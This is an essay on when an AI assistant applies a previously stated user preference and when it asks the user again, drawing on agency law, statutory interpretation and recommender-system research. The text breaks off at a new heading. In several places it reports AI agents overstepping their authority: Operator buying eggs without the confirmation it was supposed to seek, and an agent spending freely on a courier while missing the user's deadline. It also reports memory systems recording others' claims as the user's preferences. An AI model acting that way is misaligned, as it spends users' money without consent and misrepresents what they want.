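# When an AI assistant should apply a preference it was told before, and when it should ask again

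## What is an assistant deciding when an old preference meets a new request?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini store information about their users and draw on it in later conversations. This includes stated preferences, which are things a user has explicitly told the assistant they want. A stated preference spares users from repeating themselves, but only if the assistant can tell when it applies, and users rarely specify that. They state the preference during one task, and the assistant must decide during a later, different task whether to apply it, ignore it or ask.

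Suppose someone planning a summer holiday tells an assistant to "always book the cheapest flight". Five months later, they ask for a flight to a 9 a.m. work meeting in another city. The cheapest flight lands at 8.10 that morning at an airport fifty minutes from the meeting, so the slightest delay would make them late. A flight the evening before costs £70 more. Taken literally, "always" means the assistant should book the morning flight, but hardly anyone would want that reading. The old preference may still matter, though. The user may want the cheapest flight that arrives with time to spare, or may rather get up at four than pay for a hotel.

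If the assistant acts on the old preference here without asking, it extrapolates, meaning it applies a preference the user stated in one context to a different one. Context means the circumstances of a request, such as its purpose, who it affects, the time, the resources and the stakes. Nearly all of these have changed in the example. The trip is now for work, an employer may be paying, and the arrival time, which hardly mattered on holiday, matters a great deal.

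### Scope, drift and stakes

The flight request raises three doubts. The assistant cannot be sure of the preference's scope, the range of contexts it covers, because "always" may not have included work trips. There may also have been preference drift, a change over time in what the person wants, so price may no longer come first after five months. And the assistant may not know the stakes, or how bad a mistake would be. Small changes to the example can affect one of these doubts without affecting the others, so a single level of confidence cannot represent all three.

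Suppose the user asks for the work flight ten minutes after stating the preference, with a ticket they can cancel for free. Their tastes won't have changed, and a wrong booking costs nothing to undo, but it is still unclear whether a remark about holidays extends to work. Now suppose the user asks two years later for another summer holiday, again with free cancellation. The preference plainly covers this case, which is the one the user had in mind, but they may have had a child or a pay rise since then and may no longer want to change planes at midnight to save £40. Finally, suppose the user asks the day after stating the preference, for the same holiday, but needs eight tickets. There is little doubt about scope or drift, but the cheapest fare comes from an agency whose terms the assistant has not seen, so a mistake might cost nothing or the price of eight tickets.

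Doubt about whether a preference has drifted grows with time, and a quick "still the cheapest?" can clear it up. Doubt about scope can be just as great for a fresh preference as for an old one. Both are doubts about what the user wants, and the stakes determine how much of either the assistant can accept. The stakes and the doubts can also be connected. A fixed meeting raises the stakes, and it is also evidence about scope, because someone who had been thinking of fixed meetings would probably not have said "always".

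Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes known faults in a feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's email, photos and other Google data. Gemini may apply a fact about the user too broadly, filling an itinerary for Australia with coffee shops because the user likes them, or assuming that someone with a marathon coming up who asks about socks wants running socks. It may also miss a change in the user's life and suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left. In many such cases, nobody told Gemini anything. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) gives the example of a parent whose hundreds of golf-course photos suggest a love of golf, when the parent loves the son who plays, not the game. A stated preference is more reliable because the person did say it, but that doesn't settle where they meant it to apply.

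### What the assistant can do

Applying the preference and asking about it are not the only choices. There are at least six, and each has its own weakness.

| Action | With the flight request | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the preference | Book the 8.10 arrival | The user finds out from the ticket |
| Apply it and say so | Pick the 8.10 arrival and add that the choice follows the earlier request for cheap flights | Helps only if the user reads the note while a change is still cheap |
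| Set it aside | Book the evening flight | The user may have meant "always", and pays £70 and a hotel bill for nothing |
| Check a fact in the world | Look up the journey from the airport, the fare rules or the employer's travel policy | Leaves open what the user wants |
| Ask for confirmation | "Cheapest again, even though it lands at 8.10?" | Steers the user towards the option on offer |
| Ask an open question | "What matters most to you on this trip?" | Takes the most effort to answer |

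An assistant can apply stored preferences and ask a question in the same reply, and often should. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of ChatGPT's present memory system, gives an example. A user asks for help with a work trip to Singapore that has a few free days at the end. From earlier travel planning, ChatGPT has stored that this person enjoys wildlife photography, insists on strong air conditioning and prefers a quiet dinner to a crowded bar. The reply lists these preferences and plans the free days around them. It then points out that the hotel may already be fixed because this is a work trip, and ends by asking whether it is and what the exact dates are. Most of the preferences are about leisure, so they carry over to the free days. The hotel question covers the one point where the work part of the trip could overrule them.

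Checking the world and asking the user settle different doubts, though they are easy to confuse because both are ways of finding out more before acting. A timetable can show that the 8.10 arrival leaves no margin, and a fare page can show whether the ticket is refundable. Neither can show whether the user would pay £70 more and give up a night at home to be sure of arriving on time. The user can answer that, but is a poor source on how often the airport train runs. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) builds this distinction into a benchmark that scores a model's choice among storing information, using it once, verifying it and asking about it.

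An assistant can sometimes look up the answer instead of asking the user. If the employer's travel policy requires the lowest fare that arrives two hours before a meeting, reading the policy settles most of what the assistant would otherwise have asked. Looking first can also make the remaining question unnecessary. Suppose a search shows that the evening flight is the cheapest. It is still unclear whether "always" covers work trips, but both readings lead to the same ticket, so the assistant does not need to ask.

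When the assistant has to ask, a request for confirmation suits drift, where the assistant has one definite candidate and is unsure only whether it is out of date. Confirmation works less well for scope, because the user may want something the assistant would not have offered, such as the flight a colleague is on.

### How the preference reached the assistant

How well an assistant can judge this depends on the information it has. If the user stated the preference earlier in the same conversation, the assistant still has the full context, including the exact words, the holiday and the surrounding remarks.

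A settings field records a preference in the user's own words, but not the occasion that prompted it. ChatGPT has custom instructions, and Gemini has a similar field called "Instructions for Gemini" or "Saved info". Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, an older help page, gives "Always give me vegetarian recipes" as an example entry. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Gemini's saved instructions stay in force until the user deletes them.

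The most information is lost in persistent memory, which is what an assistant stores about a person and reuses across conversations, because the assistant usually writes it. As of late 2026, the three main products do this differently. ChatGPT began in 2024 with separate notes, which it wrote mostly when a user said something like "remember this", and OpenAI concedes that such notes tend to become outdated. Its present system reads across many conversations in the background and revises a general picture of the user. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, adds that memory does not retain every detail and that the summary users can inspect is only a high-level view. Claude saves individual topics during the conversation and keeps a separate memory for each project, as Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains. Gemini generates what Google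 calls "personalised insights" from past chats. In November 2026 Google began rolling out a page where users can read and edit the result. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, describes it as sorted into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, with a history of changes.

Claude's separate projects give preferences a rough scope. If the user had planned the summer holiday in its own project, the remark about cheap flights would have stayed there and not affected the work trip. But a preference for window seats would have stayed there too, even though it probably applies to all the user's trips.

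A stored preference tends to lose its date, occasion and wording. "Always book the cheapest flight", said over a holiday budget in May, can end up as "prefers cheap travel", which also covers hotels and trains and leaves out the holiday. *MemFail* (2026), a set of tests for memory systems, treats this kind of widening as an error. Under its grading instructions, a system that turns "sushi" into "Asian food" has failed to preserve the preference. The occasion can also be lost later. When a user deletes a conversation with Claude, Anthropic keeps the memory entries that came from it, so the preference can remain after any record of why the user stated it is gone.

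A stored memory can even lose track of who made a claim. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on conversations in which a claim came from a third party, a tool or the assistant itself, and the user never adopted it. The study tried seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some of the stored memories gave the claim more authority than its source allowed, for instance by recording an outsider's suggestion as the user's own preference. On average, this happened in about 18% of cases. The models stored the claim at all in only 26% of cases, so roughly two-thirds of the claims they stored had this error. In an everyday example from Venkatachary, Gemini treats a receipt for heavy-metal tickets as a sign of the user's taste, when the tickets were a present for a brother.

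Models can avoid much of this loss if they are told what to record. When Zhan and colleagues marked the claim and told the models to store it, 56% of cases went wrong. When they also told the models to record who had said it, how firmly, and whether the user had endorsed it, only 10% went wrong. They did not test dates and occasions, but a system that can record the speaker can presumably record the month and the holiday too.

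OpenAI describes ChatGPT updating what it remembers once a trip is over, rewriting "You're going to Singapore in July" as "You went to Singapore in July 2026". That works because a trip has an end date, but "Always book the cheapest flight" has no set date when it stops being true. OpenAI says it wants ChatGPT to act consistently with preferences "going forward", and its example is a vegetarian. That is nearly right for a vegetarian, whose preference covers almost every meal, but few preferences about flights are so general.

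### Over-application and the needless question

An assistant that extrapolates too readily commits over-application: it applies a preference in a context where the person would not want it applied. The 8.10 arrival is one case and the coffee-shop tour of Australia another. An assistant that is too careful asks needless questions, meaning questions whose answer it could have inferred, or whose answer would not have changed what it did. "Would you like to arrive before your meeting starts?" is needless. So is asking the holidaymaker, an hour after the remark about cheap flights, whether price matters. (Assistants also simply miss preferences that do hold, as when a user tells Gemini "I don't usually eat steak" and gets a steakhouse suggestion a week later, another of Venkatachary's examples. That looks more like a lapse of memory than a misjudgment of scope.)

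With a given amount of information, an assistant that makes fewer wrong assumptions will usually ask more needless questions. Suppose a hundred requests touch on the flight preference. The assistant judges it 95% likely in sixty of them that the user wants the cheapest ticket, 80% likely in thirty, and 50% likely in ten, and these estimates are accurate. If it acts without asking whenever the figure is above 70%, it books the wrong flight nine times and asks ten questions, five of which merely confirm the preference. If the cutoff is 90%, it makes only three wrong bookings but asks forty questions, twenty-nine of them needless. If it never asks, it makes fourteen wrong bookings. The right cutoff depends on how much harm a wrong booking does compared with an interruption, so a question may have been worth asking even if the answer only confirms the preference.

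Over-applying a preference is also harder to notice than asking a needless question. The question annoys the user immediately, but a user who gets the cheapest ticket may never learn about the evening flight. Woodward asks users who notice Gemini over-personalising to give the answer a thumbs-down or correct it ("I don't like golf"). This is reasonable for suggestions but helps less once the assistant has paid for something. Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions* reports that since August 2026, Claude's memory has carried over from chat to Cowork, an agent that operates a computer for the user. A remark made in chat can therefore affect what the agent does later, when the user may not be watching.

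Better information reduces both errors. If the stored line had kept its date and the words "while planning a summer holiday", the assistant could have judged the preference well below 80% likely to apply to the work trip and well above 80% likely to apply to a second holiday. It would then have asked about the work trip, where the answer was in doubt, and booked the holiday without asking.

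## How does the law decide how far an instruction reaches?

Agency law applies when one person acts for another, such as an auctioneer selling someone's furniture or a manager paying in someone's cheques. The principal gives the instructions, and the agent acts on them. (Here "agent" alone means a person, and "AI agent" means software that acts for a user.) Courts have dealt with problems similar to the flight problem for centuries, because principals rarely foresee what their agents will run into. In the United States, the standard summary of the rules is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts often follow it, although it isn't legislation.

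### What an agent may do

Under § 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has "actual authority" to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has expressed, that the principal wants it. Section 2.02 sets the limits of that authority. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2024), a free law textbook, reproduces and explains § 2.02.

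The law lets an agent do whatever the principal has "designated or implied", and take steps "necessary or incidental" to the principal's aim. In Open Casebook's example, someone told to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's account, but not a games console. Both kinds of authority depend on what the agent reasonably understands when deciding how to act.

If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning governs, however odd it is. Otherwise, the standard is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand the words, taking account of the context, the facts the agent has notice of, and the agent's duty of loyalty to the principal.

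"Always book the cheapest flight" plainly covers buying a ticket and the incidental step of entering a passport number. If the user once explained that "always" includes work trips, because their employer pays a fixed travel allowance and they keep what is left, the assistant knows what they meant and can book the flight that arrives at 8.10. Without that explanation, it has to read the instruction as a sensible person in its place would, knowing that the user has a 9 a.m. meeting. That person would remember that the user was talking about a summer holiday, and would hesitate to buy a ticket that leaves no margin for delay. What the user had in mind five months ago still matters, but the assistant has to interpret the instruction using the facts at the time of booking.

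One of the restatement's illustrations shows how an agent can overstep while doing the permitted act. Pat, a photographer, authorises a business manager, Anne, to endorse and deposit cheques from magazines. Anne understands from Pat's statements that she may not make other agreements for Pat. One cheque has a line printed on the back saying that endorsing it releases all claims against the publisher. Open Casebook leaves the reader to work out whether Anne has authority to release Pat's claims. Under § 2.02 she does not, because she knows that Pat meant only the deposit. An AI assistant faces the same problem when the button that buys the cheapest ticket also starts a paid membership.

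A court usually applies this test after a deal has gone wrong, to settle who bears the loss, but an assistant needs to know what to do beforehand. The wording of § 2.02 helps a little, because the test depends on the agent's viewpoint at the time of acting, not on facts that emerged later. But more than one action can be reasonable. A court might well find that a human secretary could reasonably have booked either flight, without needing to say which was better. An assistant would still have to choose between the flights, even if it had the authority to book either.

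Phrases like "has notice" are also harder to apply to software. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) points out that it is unclear how anyone would determine what an AI agent "knows" or "should know". A human secretary who could have checked the calendar but didn't would probably have no excuse for not knowing about the 9 a.m. meeting. It seems right to hold an assistant with the same access to the same standard, since checking the calendar takes almost no effort.

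### "Buy no more horses"

Deborah DeMott, a law professor at Duke University, was in charge of drafting the restatement. In a 2014 essay on how agents should interpret instructions, DeMott uses the example of an agent who buys for a menagerie and is told "Buy no more horses". Later events can make this seemingly clear order unclear.

Suppose a dealer offers a zebra to an agent who has been told not to buy horses. If the owner has always called zebras "the stripy horses", the agent knows that the order covers them and must turn the zebra down. Otherwise, the reason for the order is a better guide than a dictionary. An owner who gave the order because the stable is full won't want a zebra either, but one who gave it because visitors are tired of horses might be delighted.

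Then a horse dies, and for the first time the agent needs to know whether "no more" meant no further purchases or no increase in the total. If the owner gave the instruction because the stable was full, there is now an empty stall, and a replacement may be fine. If the owner was trying to cut the feed bill, a replacement would undo the saving.

The owner's flat ban still applies when the agent is offered a good horse at half price, even though the agent could resell it and the owner presumably likes a profit. Under § 2.02, the agent's understanding of the principal's objectives has to fit what the principal has expressed. Nearly every principal would like to be richer, so an agent who could rely on that wish could disregard nearly any order. The agent should tell the owner about the offer and, if the owner can't be reached before it lapses, let it go.

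An agent may also think the order is a mistake. If the owner believes there are twelve horses when there are five, the agent should tell the owner the real number. Under the restatement, as Kolt explains, an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want. But if the agent merely thinks that a good menagerie needs more horses, the order still applies.

These answers follow from the view of agency in DeMott (2015), *Defining agency and its scope*, which describes the agent as an extension of the principal. A trustee, by contrast, is a substitute who decides what is in someone's best interests. An agent has to interpret instructions "in light of the principal's present wishes". It therefore must not stick to the letter of an old order when the principal would now plainly want something else, or replace the principal's wishes with its own idea of what is good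 for them. An assistant acts as an extension if it avoids the 8.10 arrival because this user hates being late, but as a trustee if it avoids the flight because people perform better after a night in a hotel.

According to Kolt, DeMott asks whether an agent may ignore a known preference that it thinks is misguided and that makes no economic difference to the principal. If the agent is an extension of the principal, it should not. For example, if a user refuses to fly with an airline because its planes are ugly, the assistant should book a different airline.

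The restatement also covers preference drift in § 3.09, which ends an agent's authority when circumstances arise from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. The section sets no time limit, so five months alone would not end the authority to book cheap flights, though news of a baby might. An unspoken change of mind does not affect the agent's authority unless something else reveals it, because a revocation takes effect only once the agent has notice of it. This is fair to human agents, who could not otherwise rely on their orders. The rule also demands more of an assistant that talks to the user every day than of one that hears from them twice a year, because the first has far more evidence of what the user wants.

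### When the agent has to ask

Kolt, relying partly on DeMott's essay, writes that an agent can in some circumstances become obliged to seek clarification. But asking takes the principal's time and reduces the benefit of delegating. Principals also leave some instructions vague on purpose. They may think that the agent's training will make the agent a better judge when the time comes, or that nobody could list every contingency in advance. An agent who responds to such an instruction with a list of questions returns decisions the principal meant to delegate. And sometimes the principal can't answer in time, for example when they are on a plane and a dealer wants a decision by noon.

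The previous restatement, the *Restatement (Second) of Agency* of 1958, dealt with ambiguity in a separate section, § 44, under which an agent's authority depended largely on whether the agent should have noticed the ambiguity. An agent with no notice of the facts that made an order ambiguous could act on a reasonable belief about what the principal meant, even if the belief was wrong. An agent who should have realised that the order was ambiguous had authority only to do what the principal actually intended, except in an emergency. An agent who saw two meanings and picked one therefore risked acting without authority, so it was safer to ask.

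For an assistant, this is a better guide than general reasonableness. An assistant that books the 8.10 arrival without noticing that "always" came from a holiday conversation has made an error that better memory might prevent. If it notices this, sees that the user could mean either thing and books anyway, it has taken a risk with someone else's money. The emergency exception also applies to assistants. If the last seats are selling and the user is asleep, it is better to make a refundable booking and send a message than to do nothing.

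Authority can also grow without any new instruction. Agents interpret conduct as well as words, so a principal who keeps approving something outside the original order gives the agent reason to think it is now welcome. If the menagerie's owner grumbles at the first zebra but pays for the second and third without complaint, the agent can reasonably buy a fourth. The principal has to know what they are approving, though. A user who has taken three cheap dawn flights without ever hearing about the evening ones hasn't expressed a preference for dawn. (Approval settings in software agents run into the same difficulty.)

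### How specific consent has to be

DeMott (2015) distinguishes two ways a principal can consent. For ordinary dealings, a general consent given in advance covers later transactions within its scope, even ones the principal comes to regret. Conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, such as taking a commission from the seller, requires narrower consent. Under § 8.06, the principal must agree to a specific act, or to a specified type of act that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. The agent must also have disclosed the facts that would affect the principal's judgment, unless the principal already knows them or has shown no wish to know them.

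"Always book the cheapest flight" is a standing permission, an approval that covers future actions as well as the present one. This general consent is enough for a series of ordinary holiday bookings, but it wouldn't cover steering the user to an airport hotel that pays the assistant's maker a commission. The law requires more specific consent when the principal is at greater risk, and an assistant could sensibly do the same for any kind of risk.

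In US criminal procedure, consent to a search covers what a typical reasonable person would have understood from the exchange, and the stated object of the search generally defines its scope. The Supreme Court applied this test in *Florida v. Jimeno* (1991). A police officer told a driver that he suspected there were drugs in the car and asked to search it. The driver agreed, and the officer opened a folded paper bag on the floor and found cocaine. The Court held that the consent included the bag, because someone looking for drugs will look inside bags. It thought that consent to search a car boot would probably not extend to breaking open a locked briefcase found there.

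For the flight, the stated object was a cheap holiday. That covers the return leg, and perhaps a second holiday, but it doesn't obviously cover a work meeting. When the scope was in doubt, the majority in *Jimeno* left it to the driver to limit the search, while Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, thought the officer could simply have asked about the bag. Marshall's argument is the better one for an assistant, which is supposed to want the answer, whereas the officer and the driver were adversaries and the officer might have lost the evidence by asking. Still, a duty to ask about every closed container would produce many needless questions, and a reasonable-person test can avoid most of them.

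### Canons and default rules

Judges can interpret unclear statutes using canons of construction, which are rules of thumb about what legal texts mean. In *Statutory Default Rules* (2008), Harvard law professor Einer Elhauge opens with a conscientious judge who tries these canons and finds that they conflict. Under one canon, a statute that lists specific applications excludes the ones it doesn't list. If the user had said "Always book the cheapest flight for Lisbon and for the wedding", the instruction wouldn't cover the work trip. Under an opposing canon, the statute extends to unlisted applications when that serves the general purpose behind the listed ones. If the purpose was to save the user's own money, the instruction would cover the work trip only if the user, rather than the employer, was paying.

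Under a third canon, courts avoid interpretations that lead to absurd results. This would rule out a flight that lands after the meeting has started. It helps less with the 8.10 arrival, which is rash but not absurd, and it provides no way to choose among the remaining flights.

Critics often complain that judges invoke whichever canon produces the result they already favour. An assistant given a list of canons could likewise justify any booking. Elhauge proposes using default rules to choose the interpretation likely to best satisfy the people who made the text. A default rule fills a gap unless the parties have specified something else. For instance, when a contract doesn't specify when payment is due, courts make it due on delivery because most parties would want that, without claiming that these particular parties meant it.

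Elhauge (2002), in *Preference-Estimating Statutory Default Rules*, argues that courts should interpret unclear statutes according to the current lawmakers' preferences, if official action reveals them reliably, and otherwise estimate the preferences of the lawmakers who passed the statute. Elhauge argues that the original lawmakers would choose this rule themselves, because they would gain influence over every unclear statute while in office and give up influence over only the few they passed after they leave.

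A user needs no such bargain, because the same person stated the preference in the spring and wants a flight in the autumn. DeMott's "present wishes" leads directly to the same conclusion. Elhauge's limits on the rule are more useful here. Current preferences can settle an ambiguity but can't override a clear text, and official action has to reflect them. For an assistant, the equivalent of official action might be that the user has personally booked three evening flights for work this year. An impression that the user has seemed less worried about money lately would not count.

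Even pure estimation doesn't always favour the likeliest reading. Elhauge imagines a statute with a 40% chance that lawmakers would want the right-wing reading, 35% the left-wing one and 25% the moderate one, and argues that courts should choose the moderate reading. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce with flights. Suppose there is also a 7.10 arrival for £30 more. The user wants the 8.10 arrival with a probability of 40%, the evening flight with 35% and the 7.10 with 25%. Count one unit of dissatisfaction for each step between the flight they wanted and the flight they got, with the 7.10 in the middle:

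| Flight booked | Expected dissatisfaction |
|---|---|
| 8.10 arrival | 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.95 |
| 7.10 arrival | 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 = 0.75 |
| Evening before | 0.40 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.05 |

The 7.10 is the best choice, although it is the flight the user is least likely to want. This holds only if the compromise suits the user better than the wrong extreme would. For someone who chose the evening flight to get a proper night's sleep, the 7.10 is the worst of the three, because it means getting up even earlier. An assistant that compromises without knowing why the user might want each option can easily pick a flight that suits nobody.

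### Rules that make someone speak

When the estimates are weak, a court can deliberately adopt a reading that the legislature probably doesn't want, so that the legislature will correct it. Elhauge calls this a preference-eliciting default rule. One example is the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. Another is *Hamdan*, the 2006 Supreme Court decision that favoured the trial rights of Guantánamo detainees. The detainees had so little political influence that Congress was bound to respond if it disagreed, and it overrode the decision. If the Court had erred against them, nobody with influence would have pressed for a correction.

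Elhauge (2002), in *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules*, gives the condition for using such a rule. One reading must be so much more likely to draw a response that this outweighs a weak estimate in favour of another. In symbols, let reading A be right with probability *p*, and reading B otherwise. Let *a* be the chance that someone corrects A if it is wrong, and *b* the chance that someone corrects B if it is wrong. If an uncorrected error costs one unit and a correction costs nothing, the court should choose B when

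*p*(1 − *b*) < (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*).

If an error is equally likely to be corrected whichever reading the court chooses, the court should choose the reading more likely to be right. If a wrong choice of reading B has an 80% chance of being corrected and a wrong choice of reading A has a 10% chance, B is the better choice until A is about 82% likely to be right. That threshold is lower when corrections are burdensome.

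Contract law has a similar device, which Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner named the "penalty default" in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). A penalty default is a term that at least one party would dislike, which gives that party a reason to write a different one. Under American sales law, courts will supply a missing price but generally won't enforce a contract that omits the quantity. The parties can easily state a quantity that a court would struggle to guess, so the rule gets them to write it down. The English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854) similarly gives people with unusually high stakes a reason to disclose them beforehand. A mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft, and the owners could not recover the lost profits because the carrier had no reason to foresee them.

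An assistant could copy this by choosing whichever flight the user is more likely to object to. The user would see an unwanted evening flight as an extra £70, but might not notice an unwanted dawn flight until the morning of the meeting. The user is therefore more likely to correct the evening flight, which gives the difference in the chance of correction that Elhauge requires. The other requirements, that the user notice the default and know what they would prefer instead, are less certain to be met. Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar doubt that consumers do either, in an abstract that appears in Public Citizen's *Bar-Gill & Ben-Shahar Paper*, because consumers have limited information about what a default contains and how well it suits them. Consumers may therefore not opt out of a bad default when it concerns technical matters that they rarely experience and have only crude preferences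 about. Baggage rules and rebooking terms fit that description well, and arrival times less so.

The correction also has to come in time. A legislature can amend a statute after a court has interpreted it, but Elhauge notes that the parties to a contract have to clarify it before they sign. Similarly, a user has a day or so to reverse an assistant's purchase of a refundable ticket, but is bound by a non-refundable one, like someone who has already signed a contract.

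The main difference is that a court can't easily ask the legislature what it meant, so it has to provoke an answer by imposing a result. An assistant can usually get the same information by asking, without spending £70 on a flight the user may not want. Penalty defaults therefore have only a small role, when someone sets the assistant up. An assistant that won't buy any ticket until the user sets a spending limit resembles the rule on missing quantities. The user has to state the limit only once, at the start, when doing so takes little effort.

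### Applying agency law to AI agents

Legal scholars have begun to apply these rules to software. Kolt considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The order leaves open which platform the agent may use, what transactions it may enter and how it may handle marketing. Kolt expects that AI agents will have to interpret such orders much as people do. To improve the results, Kolt suggests both binding agents by a duty of loyalty to the user and training "humble" agents, which remain uncertain about what the user wants and so are more likely to ask.

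One objection to borrowing from agency law is that AI systems don't face the same penalties as human agents. A human agent who exceeds an order can be sued or dismissed, and that threat is much of the reason people read orders carefully. An AI system is not a legal person and has no money to lose. Kolt accepts much of this, arguing that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all work poorly on systems that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret.

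In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), Deven Desai, a professor of business law, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, both at Georgia Tech, treat agency law as a specification for the software instead of applying it to the software directly. The law provides a list of goals to meet and harms to avoid, and engineers have to build systems that meet it. Legal responsibility stays with the companies. Desai and Riedl point to a case in which the software on Air Canada's website promised a passenger a price that the airline didn't want to honour. Air Canada argued that the software was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost. Nobody can sue an assistant, but that matters much less on this approach, because the restatement's rules serve as design requirements and someone can still sue the maker.

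Desai and Riedl also suggest distinguishing between two times when an AI agent can ask a question. It can clarify the scope of its authority when it receives the instruction ("Does 'cheapest' apply to work trips too?"), or it can seek confirmation just before it acts ("Shall I buy this ticket?"). Confirmation protects against a wrong purchase but doesn't settle what to do on the next trip, so the agent may have to ask again every month. OpenAI's Operator, an early AI agent from January 2025, was supposed to ask before any significant or irreversible action, but it bought a Washington Post reporter a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without checking first.

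Another of their examples concerns a user who wants a document at an office "by tomorrow at 9 a.m." and adds that it's urgent. The AI agent picks the most expensive courier and reports a cost of $150. Desai and Riedl propose that the agent should be able to explain that it did so because the user stressed urgency and set no limit on price. That would help the user judge whether the agent stayed within its authority, but only after the money was spent. The agent also promises delivery before 10 a.m. It has treated the vague word "urgent" as permission to spend freely without securing the 9 a.m. deadline, which was the only exact term in the request.

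Desai and Riedl add that much depends on whose agent the software is. OpenAI's published rules for its models in 2025 ranked the instructions of the business deploying a model above those of the user. They argue that if such a model declined to tell a customer about a competitor's product, it would in law be acting for the business. Agency law expects an agent to resolve doubts about an order loyally, in the principal's favour. An assistant that answers to a travel company first could take "cheapest" to mean the cheapest fare that company sells, and closer attention to the user's context would not correct that.

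*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes three uses of law in designing AI: as a source of rules to comply with, as a set of methods for interpreting rules in new situations, and as a model for structures of trust and cooperation. The second use is the one relevant to remembered preferences. Kolt and colleagues suggest that canons could help with ambiguous written principles, such as those in the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude.

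Luxi He and colleagues tested this idea in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They took 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and had a panel of language models judge whether responses complied with written principles. The models often disagreed about what a principle required. The researchers then tried two remedies from law. They rewrote ambiguous principles, as a legislature or regulator might, and gave the models instructions for interpreting them, much as canons guide judges. Both remedies made the models' judgments significantly more consistent.

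Consistency is a sensible goal for a rule that applies to everyone, because people need to know what to expect from it. It is weaker evidence that a personal preference has been interpreted correctly, because one user knows, or can work out, what they want. A panel of models could agree unanimously that "always" includes work trips when the user didn't mean it to, and the user could miss the meeting as a result.

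## How long does a preference last, and does it carry over to other situations?

Agency law requires an agent to follow the principal's present wishes, but it gives no figure for how long a wish usually lasts. Engineers who build recommender systems, the software that picks films, products or posts to show each user, have tried to measure this because outdated information about a user's taste leads to poor suggestions. Medical researchers study it because doctors sometimes have to treat patients who can no longer speak, based on wishes those patients expressed years earlier.

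### Koren's model of changing taste

Netflix once released more than 100 million dated film ratings, which about half a million customers had given between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005, and ran a competition to predict ratings better. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, used these ratings to build a model in which both films and people change. It predicts how many stars user *u* will give film *i* on day *t*:

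r̂ᵤᵢ(t) = μ + bᵢ(t) + bᵤ(t) + qᵢ · [ pᵤ(t) + (1/√nᵤ) Σ yⱼ ]

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | The average of all ratings |
| bᵢ(t) | How far film *i* stands above or below that average, with a separate adjustment for each period of about ten weeks |
| bᵤ(t) | How generously user *u* rates films on day *t* |
| qᵢ | The film's values on a set of features that the model finds for itself, such as comedy versus drama |
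| pᵤ(t) | How much the user likes each of those features on day *t* |
| (1/√nᵤ) Σ yⱼ | An adjustment for which films the user has chosen to rate, whatever the score; nᵤ is the number of those films, and each film *j* among them contributes yⱼ |

The dot means the model multiplies the film's value on each feature by the user's liking for that feature and adds up the results. In Koren's example of the simpler terms, the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to be rated half a star above average, and Joe, a critical user, rates films 0.3 stars below average. Those terms predict that Joe will give *Titanic* 3.9 stars, before any adjustment for whether he likes this sort of film.

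Taste itself has three parts:

pᵤ(t) = pᵤ + αᵤ devᵤ(t) + pᵤ,ₜ

Here pᵤ is the lasting part, αᵤ devᵤ(t) is a gradual drift, and pᵤ,ₜ is a deviation that applies to a single day. devᵤ(t) is the number of days between *t* and the average date of the user's ratings, raised to the power 0.4, with a minus sign for earlier dates. Koren chose 0.4 because it predicted best. With this power, drift slows as the number of days grows, so four times as many days produce only about 1.7 times the change. The user's generosity, bᵤ(t), has the same three parts.

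Koren also tested versions of the model without the taste terms. Allowing for gradual changes in how generously each user rated cut the typical error from 0.9771 stars to 0.9731. Adding one-day deviations cut it to 0.9605, an improvement three times as large. People tend to give similar scores to everything they rate on the same day. Koren suggests that this may come from their mood, the effect of one rating on the next, or another member of the household using the account. Some apparent changes of taste may therefore reflect a passing mood or a different person. A model with two hundred ratings from someone can detect an unusual day, but an assistant that has heard only one remark about cheap flights can't tell whether the remark was typical of the user.

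The simplest way to handle changing preferences is to discard old data or give it less weight. Koren tried reducing the weight of older ratings at many rates of decay. Predictions improved as the decay got weaker and were best with no decay, even though users' tastes changed over the years. The full model kept every rating and tracked these changes. Its typical error was 0.8799 stars, compared with 0.8911 for the same model without the tracking.

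Koren gives two reasons for the result: old preferences can stay true, and old ratings show which films tend to appeal to the same people. Koren thinks the second reason matters more. If thousands of people loved the same two films in 2001, that helps predict what someone else will enjoy in 2005, even if all those people's tastes have since changed. An assistant working from one user's notes doesn't get this benefit from an old remark.

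Koren does let old ratings fade in a second model, which predicts a user's rating of a film from that user's ratings of related films. An old rating loses influence at a rate the model learns for each user, since some people are more consistent than others. The model still gives all ratings equal weight when learning which films are related. An assistant could similarly keep the remark about cheap flights, with its date, and decide how much it counts only when a request arrives.

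### Lasting taste and the needs of the moment

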